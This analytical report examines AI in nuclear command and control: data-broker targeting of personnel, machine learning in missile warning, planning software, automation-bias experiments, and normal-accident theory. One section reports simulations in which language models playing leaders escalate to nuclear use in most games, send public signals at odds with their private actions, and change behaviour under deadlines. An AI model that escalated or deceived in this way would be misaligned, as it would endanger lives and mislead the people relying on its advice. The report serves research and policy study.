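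Commercial data may now make nuclear personnel easy to find and study. A smartphone can exchange up to 200 fields of data with a phone mast, and some of this reaches app makers and data brokers, who sell it. A foreign government could buy or steal such data, use AI to identify people with nuclear duties, and build a profile of each. It could then harass, deceive or blackmail them, or distract many of them at once through private messages that no employer monitors. One interviewee described "digital decimation", an attack prepared over years that, when activated, would reduce the ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more.

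The military screens people for nuclear work, looking for poor judgement, doubtful loyalty or anything that would expose them to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues argue that this screening treats a person's vulnerability as independent of what an adversary does. It can identify someone with large debts, but it is not designed to detect a foreign intelligence service trying to influence 200 people with no obvious problems. Many nuclear procedures require two people to act together, but that safeguard also weakens if the same campaign can influence both.

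Several interviewees worried that faked recordings of trusted people, corrupted data and attacks on sensors could together distort what a president believes during a crisis. The president might then order a mistaken retaliation or refuse to believe a genuine warning. Keeping a human in charge would not prevent either error, since that person would be relying on false information.

The study is a collection of expert concerns, not a consensus or a measure of how likely these threats are. It gives no case of an adversary using commercial data to disable a nuclear crew, although such data are on sale and crew members cannot avoid producing them. Its closest example is a Ukrainian missile strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers, which the Russian government blamed on the soldiers' use of mobile phones. That explanation deserves some suspicion because it blamed the troops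 rather than their commanders.

One interviewee, the physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, proposed planting decoys in commercial databases, such as an invented missile launch officer. Nobody would have an innocent reason to approach the invented officer, so any attempt would be a warning that someone was looking for real launch officers.

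## Machine learning in early warning

A warning system can raise a false alarm even if every part works and nobody has tampered with it. Its sensors measure heat and radar echoes, and crews and software must work out whether these come from a missile. Machine learning may help them do this better, but it also brings errors that existing checks may not catch.

### From a rocket plume to the president

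Warning satellites carry sensors that detect the intense infrared radiation a large rocket motor gives off during the few minutes it burns. The main US satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they circle the Earth once a day and so keep the same region in view. Sunlit clouds and gas flares are also bright in infrared. The oldest US warning satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

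To pick out a possible missile from this background, software estimates how bright each point in the image should be, flags any point that is much brighter, and checks whether it moves from one image to the next. Engineers choose how much brighter a point must be to be flagged. A lower threshold catches fainter missiles but also lets through more sunlit clouds, so setting it means trading one half of the always/never requirement against the other.

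The next step is to classify the missile. A missile speeds up, brightens and dims in a characteristic pattern as its stages burn out and drop away. Software compares the track with the patterns of known missiles, and an analyst checks the match. This gives the missile's type, launch point and rough heading.

After the missile's motors burn out, there is much less heat to detect. Ground radars take over once the missile rises above their horizon, which for an ICBM takes several more minutes. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so a sunlit cloud that looks like a missile in infrared will not look like one on radar. Radars also produce false alarms. In October 1960, a new US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree, which specialists call dual phenomenology, is useful because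 the two are unlikely to produce false alarms at the same moment.

Assessment combines the two, and NORAD's commander judges how much confidence the warning deserves. The president hears a few sentences on the conference call, and probably nobody on the call has looked at the measurements behind them.

### Where machine learning enters

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. A trained model could help at any step. In detection, it could learn what clouds normally look like at a given hour and season. In classification, it could sort tracks. Agahi reports that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing such software for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

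A model could combine data from different sources during assessment. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans in September 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. A model could also monitor the sensors for odd readings that suggest a malfunction.

An error does more damage the later it enters the warning process. When a model mistakes a cloud for a missile during detection, the classifier, the analyst and the radar crews can all still catch the error. But if a model combines satellite and radar data incorrectly, commanders receive a wrong result that two sensors seem to have confirmed.

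The best-documented plan for machine learning in US missile warning is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a ground system that processes satellite data. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that it was to use machine learning to analyse warning data and pass them on quickly. Its open design allows it to take in data from other sensors. Dave Wajsgras, an executive at the contractor Raytheon, compared it to a smartphone. Raytheon had built the operating system, and the Air Force, universities and small companies could write applications for particular kinds of data.

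Machine learning is convenient for early warning, but each application adds software that could introduce errors into the warning picture. It would also replace analysis that people still do partly by hand. That would account for much of the gain in speed, but it might also remove a human check.

### Next-Generation OPIR and FORGE in late 2026

FORGE is the ground segment of the Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the programme's other two parts are a pair of geosynchronous satellites and a pair in polar orbit that would cover the far north.

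The Space Force meant to launch the first geosynchronous satellite in September 2025, but trouble with the sensor and a crowded launch schedule delayed it to March 2026 at the earliest, according to Breaking Defense's *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (2026). Lockheed Martin finished the satellite in January. In February a booster on a Vulcan rocket malfunctioned during another mission, and United Launch Alliance, which makes the rocket, stopped flying Vulcans.

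GAO reported in July that the Next Generation OPIR GEO launch would come no earlier than October. Late that month, United Launch Alliance expected Vulcan to fly again in mid-November with Amazon satellites, which Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) showed arriving for assembly. The Space Force had meanwhile moved six national security launches to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). WFMD's *Next Generation OPIR GEO* (2026), apparently a Lockheed Martin advertisement, still described the system as in development on 9 November, and no launch seems to have been reported by early December.

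Software caused some of the earlier trouble. GAO reports that testers found many anomalies in the flight software for the first sensor payload, and that the subcontractor responded by hiring more testers and working around the clock. The subcontractor attributed its cost overrun of about $340 million to complex software and engineering problems. GAO gives no indication that machine learning was involved. The programme office said that its 2025 cyber tests led to no significant findings.

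The polar satellites may never be launched. In its 2027 budget request, the Space Force proposed ending that part of the programme, on which it had already spent $2.1 billion, because it expects newer satellites in low and medium orbits to cover the poles (isstracker.pl's *Northrop Grumman delivers sensor for missile-warning satellite as Pentagon cancels program*). But Congress had barred the Pentagon from using 2026 funds to pause or cancel the polar satellites, according to Particle.news' *Space Force Moves to End Polar Missile-Warning Program as Northrop Delivers Sensor*. GAO's July assessment still gave launch dates of September 2028 and September 2030.

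The Space Force retired its oldest satellites without waiting for the replacements. The last two from the Defense Support Program, which began launching in 1970, went out of service in September 2026. Infrared warning now depends mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System, the generation between the retired satellites and the replacements.

FORGE's progress is harder to establish. Dumbacher and Stoutland cited a GAO warning that the ground system might not be ready when the first satellite arrived. GAO's 2026 assessment rates the two pairs of satellites separately but mentions the ground segment's modernisation only in passing, with no date or rating. It does not show how much machine learning FORGE uses or whether crews rely on it yet. The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes this use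 as "clearly taking a back seat" to the use of AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from simulated data and a faulty computer chip. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 is closer to the errors a trained detector might make, because the sensor was working and the signal was real.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported the launch of one American ICBM, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were at their worst in years.

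The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the satellite, the sun and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight glinted off high clouds into the sensor, and the software classified the glints as missile plumes.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. Ground radars found nothing in the minutes that followed. He later admitted he had not been sure. The common claim that one man prevented a nuclear war that night probably goes too far, because his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and they would have had the radar results too.

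Petrov's main argument was about what an American attack would look like, which better processing of infrared images could not have told him. Agahi similarly argues that AI software may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

The Soviet software did not use machine learning, and it's not obvious whether machine learning would have done better. A model trained on several years of images, with such glints labelled as clouds, might have immediately classified them correctly, but the images from the system's first few months might not have included any. Soviet engineers eventually addressed the problem by checking the warnings against a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, which viewed the same place from a different angle.

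### How a trained detector goes wrong

The most basic problem is that no recordings of a large nuclear attack exist to train a model on. Recordings of single launches are plentiful because countries often test missiles and launch satellites, and the Defense Support Program also recorded Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. A model can therefore learn from real examples to distinguish a missile from a fire, but not a large nuclear attack from everything else. Developers can train the model on simulated attacks, but it then learns the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation. If an enemy's plan differs from those assumptions, a high test score is weak evidence that the model would recognize the attack.

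The second problem is that conditions change after a model is trained. Sensors on a new satellite have different noise from those that supplied the training data. A new missile may manoeuvre or burn in an unfamiliar way, which is one of the reasons for building Next-Gen OPIR. War would bring the biggest change, with many launches at once, burning cities, and some satellites damaged or jammed, so the model's inputs would differ most from its training data when accurate warning mattered most.

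A classifier whose only labels are "missile", "aircraft" and "background" will assign one of them even to an object that is none of the three, sometimes with a high confidence score. The score mostly reflects how closely the object resembles the training examples for that label, compared with the examples for the others. An operator may misread a score of 0.98 as a 98 percent chance that a missile is in flight. Engineers can add an "unknown" label or test whether an input looks unfamiliar, but these methods can also fail on inputs nobody anticipated.

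An enemy could cause such errors on purpose. Deceiving sensors is an old idea, and a bright enough fire or a cheap rocket might draw attention without any AI. Machine learning adds the risk of inputs crafted to fool the model, which researchers have used many times against ordinary image classifiers. Doing the same to a missile-warning satellite would be much harder, since the attacker would have to control how a rocket plume looks from 36,000 kilometres away and would not normally have a copy of the model. Corrupting the training data or the software on the ground looks easier. No one is publicly known to have fooled a missile-warning model in either way.

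The last difficulty is that crews have little time to check a warning. The officers who dismissed the false warning of June 1980 did not need to know about the faulty chip, because they could check the direct sensor data. Crews using a trained model could do much the same if they had the raw data and tested it themselves instead of simply accepting the model's label. But if the model had found a pattern too faint for a person to check, they would have to either trust the model or ignore it, because nobody can analyze a neural network in five minutes.

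This is a point in favour of software like Northrop Grumman's, because an operator can check an object's speed and altitude without understanding how the model weighs them.

### What an alarm is worth

In missile warning, as in network defence, false alarms outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given an observed effect, shows by how much. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

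Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in a million. If there is an attack, the sensor raises an alarm 99.9 percent of the time. If there is none, it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An alarm here means a warning that has survived the first routine checks. When one occurs, the probability that it is real is:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

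A million days contain one attack, which the sensor almost certainly detects, and about 100 false alarms, so about 1 percent of alarms are real.

| Arrangement | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | About 1 | 10 | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors of the original quality, both raising an alarm | About 1 | 0.01 | About 99% |
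| Two such sensors, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | About 1 | 10 | About 9% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms would be an excellent result for a machine-learning project, but ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. Adding a second sensor no better than the first helps far more if its false alarms are independent of the first's. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms, almost all of that gain disappears. Even if it repeats only one in a hundred, about half of the alarms that both sensors report will be false.

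Machine learning could unintentionally link satellite and radar warnings. Developers might use the same model, or models trained on the same simulated attacks, for both the satellite and the radar data. Or a satellite alarm might cause the radar software to search one patch of sky with a lower detection threshold, making it more likely to mistake noise for a missile. The satellites and radars would still rely on different physics, but their alarms would no longer be independent.

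Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm has drawbacks too. If each sensor misses 1 attack in 1,000, the requirement roughly doubles the chance of missing an attack, to about 2 in 1,000. It also delays the alarm until the missile comes over the radar's horizon.

The least certain number in the example is the chance of an attack. If it rose to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm from the single original sensor would be real about 91 percent of the time. Officers would have good reason to believe the alarm even though the sensor had not improved, which is why a false alarm in a crisis is so dangerous. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, and he had to guess the chance of an attack himself.

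### The evidence for and against

Supporters expect machine learning to let crews use more sources, dismiss more false alarms and give the president more time, all of which are plausible. FORGE's open design and the Defense Innovation Unit's plans are evidence that the Pentagon wants to combine more sources, but not that doing so has improved any warning. The newer satellites in low and medium orbits should help, since a second viewing angle would probably have shown that the glints behind the 1983 Soviet false alarm were not missiles. But like the older satellites, they carry infrared sensors, so they cannot replace radar as a check that uses different physics.

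There is little evidence on whether machine learning reduces false alarms. Northrop Grumman's software was meant to reduce false tracks, but Agahi says only that it could help "if successful", and no public figures show how well it worked. The Space Force can measure this, because operators could count false tracks every day. Serious false alarms like the one in 1983 are too rare to measure this way, and a model that removes thousands of ordinary errors could still cause one.

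Monitoring the sensors for faults may be the most promising use of machine learning. Faulty equipment has caused several of the known false alarms, and engineers have a lot of data on how sensors normally behave. A mistaken fault report could lead a crew to dismiss a real warning, but the crew could check the report against other sensors.

If better software cut the processing of a satellite warning from two minutes to thirty seconds, the president would gain a useful minute and a half out of a missile flight of about half an hour. But the missile would not come over the radar's horizon any sooner, and radar confirmation is what makes the warning believable. The extra time reduces risk only if people spend it on checking. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, lists longer decision time among the ways AI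 could reduce nuclear risk and shorter decision time among the ways it could increase it.

McDonnell and colleagues also list most of the doubts, including poor training data, interference by an adversary, and unpredictable interactions when several AI systems work together. The list draws on existing research and two day-long workshops with experts, so it shows which failures are credible but not how often they would occur. Agahi's example of harm is the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in a campaign where the US military used AI to help identify targets. That was a failure in choosing targets, which is a different task from missile warning, so it provides little evidence of how well a model can recognise a rocket plume.

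Both sides are arguing largely without test results from real warning systems. The doubts deserve more weight when the model merges the satellite and radar data, because an error there could remove the independence that makes two sensors much better than one. They deserve less weight when the model only ranks bright spots for an analyst to check and the radar crews still reach their own conclusion from their own data.

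## Planning tools and AI advice to commanders

Once a warning has passed the checks, the president has to choose a response. The options come from plans prepared with software by staff at US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces. There is no public plan to let software make the final choice, but it can strongly influence the person who does.

### How software shapes a decision it does not make

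Planners routinely work out how many warheads each target needs. Suppose they want at least a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and each warhead independently has a probability p of destroying its target. Two warheads then succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, this comes to 96 percent, so two warheads per target are enough. If p is 0.75, it comes to just under 94 percent, and every target needs a third. This small change in p increases the strike from 200 warheads to 300. These numbers are invented, but a president presented with a real strike option would probably not be told the estimate of p behind it.

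Advice about how an enemy will react is much harder for a planner to check than that calculation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) describes the kind of advice he would like commanders to have. He works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and RealClearDefense first published the article. In his example, planners ask an AI model how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that China does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii.

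That forecast depends on its inputs, such as profiles of Chinese leaders and assumptions about their aims. A commander who sees only the four percentages cannot tell what the developers left out. The wording also matters, because the same forecast could appear on a screen as an 88 percent chance of no nuclear response or as about a one-in-eight chance of a nuclear attack on US territory.

Peters would also have the model compare strike options to find which would most likely end the war and which would most likely bring a full-scale nuclear reply. The same option might be the most likely to do both. If the software combines the two likelihoods into a single ranking, whoever wrote the formula has already decided how much nuclear risk is worth taking. An option nobody entered, such as waiting a day, will not appear in the ranking.

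If planning software can compare a dozen options in seconds, commanders may use the time saved to question the results, or they may feel pressure to decide just as quickly.

### ISPAN and its successor

For years, the main software for US nuclear war planning was the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). Few details are public, but Dumbacher and Stoutland quote a description of it as "right in the decision-making process". One part let different military commands work on a plan together. The other, the Mission Planning and Analysis System, helped planners develop targets and match weapons to them. After the Air Force updated the system's 1980s technology, it could quickly produce a wider range of targeting recommendations. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) set out $156.5 million for a further upgrade in fiscal years 2018 to 2024.

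One aim of this work was to show leaders the effects of nuclear and conventional strikes together. This could reduce risk if it helps them see that a conventional strike would achieve the objective. But a screen that compares both by the number of targets destroyed could also make a nuclear weapon look like a more effective conventional one.

The most ambitious idea was to automate "courses of action", meaning complete plans for responding to a situation. In an early contract notice, the government sought an automated suite to produce them, but Dumbacher and Stoutland found that it had never awarded the contracts. It is unclear from later budget descriptions whether anyone revived the idea.

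ISPAN no longer seems to have its own budget. HigherGov's *Integrated Strat Plan & Analy Network (ISPAN)*, a page on a website that summarises federal spending, lists a procurement request of zero for fiscal year 2025. The software is now part of a larger programme, the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which combines six older ones. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)* lists a research request of $75.2 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $62.8 million spent in 2024.

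| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mission Planning and Analysis System | Develops nuclear and conventional attack options |
| Global Adaptive Planning Collaborative Information Environment | Lets commands plan together, in advance or during a crisis |
| Decision Support System | Shows national leaders threats and response options on a mobile display |
| Nuclear Planning and Execution System | Helps staff at fixed and mobile sites to change and carry out plans in real time |
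| Force Status Readiness | Tracks the condition of missiles, aircraft, submarines and key personnel |
| Force Survivability Analysis and Management | Analyses threats to the forces and their weak points |

The Decision Support System is the tool closest to the president. Its first module is for the nuclear command conference, the call on which advisers set out the options, so very few people would be left to catch an error.

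Combining the six programmes should reduce mistakes made when staff copy data between systems. It could also create a common-cause failure. For example, if a status record wrongly lists a submarine as out of action, the error might reach the planners, the leaders' display and the conference call. The people involved might then take the three matching reports as confirmation.

The Air Force also plans to deliver new software continuously instead of in occasional large releases. Security fixes will arrive sooner, but a tool may behave differently from the version staff trained on.

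HigherGov's descriptions of these programmes mention analysis, modelling and decision support, but not machine learning. Dumbacher and Stoutland's executive summary refers to planning tools that use machine learning, but their account of ISPAN describes only automation. Some of the planning work is too secret to describe in a public budget, so the lack of any mention of machine learning is weak evidence that it isn't used. The safest conclusion is that nuclear planning relies heavily on software and that there is little public evidence of AI in it.

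### What officials have promised and what is in use

In testimony quoted by Peters, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". At a conference in 2024, he said the command was exploring all possible technologies for modernising NC3. He also called for research into the chains of failure that AI could set off in nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

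These are statements of intent, and none identifies an AI tool that nuclear planners use today. The quoted testimony also leaves unclear whether Cotton wants to accelerate the decisions themselves or only the analysis, which would leave more time for the decision. The difference matters because even Peters, who favours AI advice, accepts that greatly speeding up nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good.

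Scharre and Depp pointed to continuing work on AI for the cyber security of NC3 as of June 2026, but most of the Pentagon's effort was still going into non-nuclear uses. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff to identify targets. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that planned spending for the programme that pays for its licences and development was more than $103 million in fiscal year 2025 and more than $240 million in 2026. The Pentagon proposed more than $2 billion for 2027.

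Unlike anything in Cotton's testimony, Maven has been used in a war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US commanders used it extensively against Iran, getting information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An Army corps had earlier used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Officers who have worked this way may well expect the same speed from nuclear planning.

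AI in conventional military systems could also start a nuclear crisis. Daniel Boguslaw argues in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* that the military is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before they take off. Such a tool might predict a launch and identify launchers to strike. In one respect it would be more dangerous than a faulty warning system, because radar can confirm a missile in flight but not an intention to launch one. Boguslaw relies on government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks, which are better evidence of the military's interest than of working systems.

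### Experiments on automation bias

People can trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Both errors have contributed to deaths. In 2003, the standard practice of Patriot air defence missile crews was to rely on the automatic settings, and errors in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents in which three people died. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

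*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people follow advice in a simple military task. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all of the aircraft clearly.

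In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time.

Their willingness to follow the algorithm depended on how much they already knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The 16 percent estimate is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered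 both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, against 9.0 percent for the survey group. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the survey group.

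The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was, as a trainer would want. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had completed extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was human made little difference.

However, the cadets were already much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and still found a difference, but they did not show that military training caused it. They also ran the two surveys three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

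The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that when the algorithm contradicted a participant's first answer, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. But the cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received advice in 44 percent of them, or about 520 rounds). The calculation therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice, so the true level of distrust is probably much lower.

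Even the encouraging result about wrong advice is of limited use for nuclear command. The cadets could check the algorithm by looking at a wing, but a general cannot check a forecast of Chinese intentions that way. The experiment also did not test whether people notice what a machine leaves out, which matters a lot for software that selects options. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Staff might therefore be least prepared to question a planning tool that had performed well in every exercise for ten years.

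### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied the advice itself by having language models play out nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios covered the credibility of an alliance, scarce resources, fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime.

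On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced was informed that it was an accident.

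No model gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21, and this result attracted the headlines. Payne also reports that strategic nuclear attacks were rare, so most of these games presumably involved more limited use. The commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats.

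The effect of deadlines is probably more useful to know than the 95 percent figure. Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Each model played only about a dozen games, so the exact percentages mean little. But anyone who tested that model only in open-ended games would have seriously misjudged it, and real nuclear crises often have deadlines.

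Payne's study improved on two 2024 studies, which used simpler games or single decisions. One found that several models tended to escalate. The other found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Developers have since replaced the models tested in 2024 and released newer ones than the three Payne tested.

These simulations do not show what would happen in a command led by people. Payne's models acted as the leaders, with no staff to object, no allies to consult and no lives at risk. Every game also had a winner, which may have discouraged compromise, and no human players faced the same scenarios. To learn how AI advice affects commanders, researchers would need to give similar crises to experienced officers, some with a model's help and some without, and see whether their decisions differ. The simulations do show that a language model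 can recommend nuclear use in fluent strategic language, so developers cannot assume that its training has ruled this out.

A model that gives sensible advice in a nuclear exercise could behave differently in a real crisis. One of Payne's models, for example, changed its behavior once it faced a deadline.

### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

Almost everyone in this debate wants a person to make the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for the major nuclear powers to commit to this formally and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such firebreaks could stop an AI system from acting, but they would do nothing about bad advice, because a person takes the resulting action.

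Many specialists therefore consider a human decision-maker necessary but insufficient. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that existing systems could worsen people's blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

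A human decision-maker adds protection only by sometimes disagreeing with the machine for good reasons. Petrov could do this in 1983 because he had his own idea of what an American attack would look like. A president who knew about the crisis only from one AI summary would have much less basis for disagreeing. The president would need another source of information, the time to use it, and advisers who were free to disagree with the software.

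Peters replies that nuclear strategy is mainly about predicting how an enemy will react in situations that have hardly ever occurred, and that it would be irresponsible to ignore AI models if they can do this better than people. He wants the model to be one input among several, with no authority over targets or decisions. This is reasonable, and human judgement is not a very high standard to beat, since leaders misread each other in past crises.

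But nobody knows whether the models predict better, and finding out would be very hard. Keay and Peters (2025), in *Learning to Love the Bomb?*, acknowledge that no one has fought a limited nuclear war and that any conclusions about one are provisional. Researchers would need to observe roughly 70 comparable crises to distinguish a 10 percent risk of nuclear retaliation from a 20 percent risk with ordinary statistical confidence. A model's record on conventional crises would be some evidence, but it might not carry over to nuclear ones. The figures of 68, 20, 10 and 2 percent in Peters's example therefore look far more precise than any real forecast could be.

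AI advice is easier to defend when it does not depend on such numbers. In peacetime, planners could ask a model for Chinese reactions they had overlooked and judge each one on its merits. Rejecting a foolish suggestion would take a few minutes, and a good one might prevent a disastrous plan. During a crisis, a ranked list with percentages would be harder to question and more tempting to follow. Peacetime use still needs care, because a wrong assumption that enters a war plan can stay there for years, and the president may have only minutes to notice it.

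## Shared networks and connections between nuclear and conventional systems

Engineers can test a power switch, a warning classifier or a planning tool on its own, but they cannot test every way these systems might affect one another. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, counts more than 150 NC3 systems (Gebara 2026, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*), and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of 250. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n systems, or about 11,000 for 150 systems and 31,000 for 250. Most of these pairs have no direct connection, but a problem in one system can still reach another through a third, so the whole can fail even if every system passes its own tests.

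Research has a similar gap. In *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2022), Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky point out that most studies examine one kind of technology at a time, although armed forces will adopt several at once and combine them.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The classic account of such failures is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand, often because one part does several jobs. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time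 to notice a problem and stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

The 2008 silo fire involved complex interactions because nobody foresaw that a rebuilt battery charger and a new climate-control system would together let hydrogen collect. But the gas took weeks to build up, so an inspection could have caught it, whereas a missile warning leaves only minutes to respond.

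Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

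Sagan also argued that safety measures can create new dangers. In the 1960s a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs regularly circled the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the bomber's crew could report whether the base had been attacked if the radar went silent. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If the plane had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar and the aircraft would have gone silent together, as they would in a Soviet attack.

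Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Their explanation, known as high-reliability theory, is that good organisations put safety first, keep spare people and equipment, let junior staff act on problems they see, and constantly train and learn from errors.

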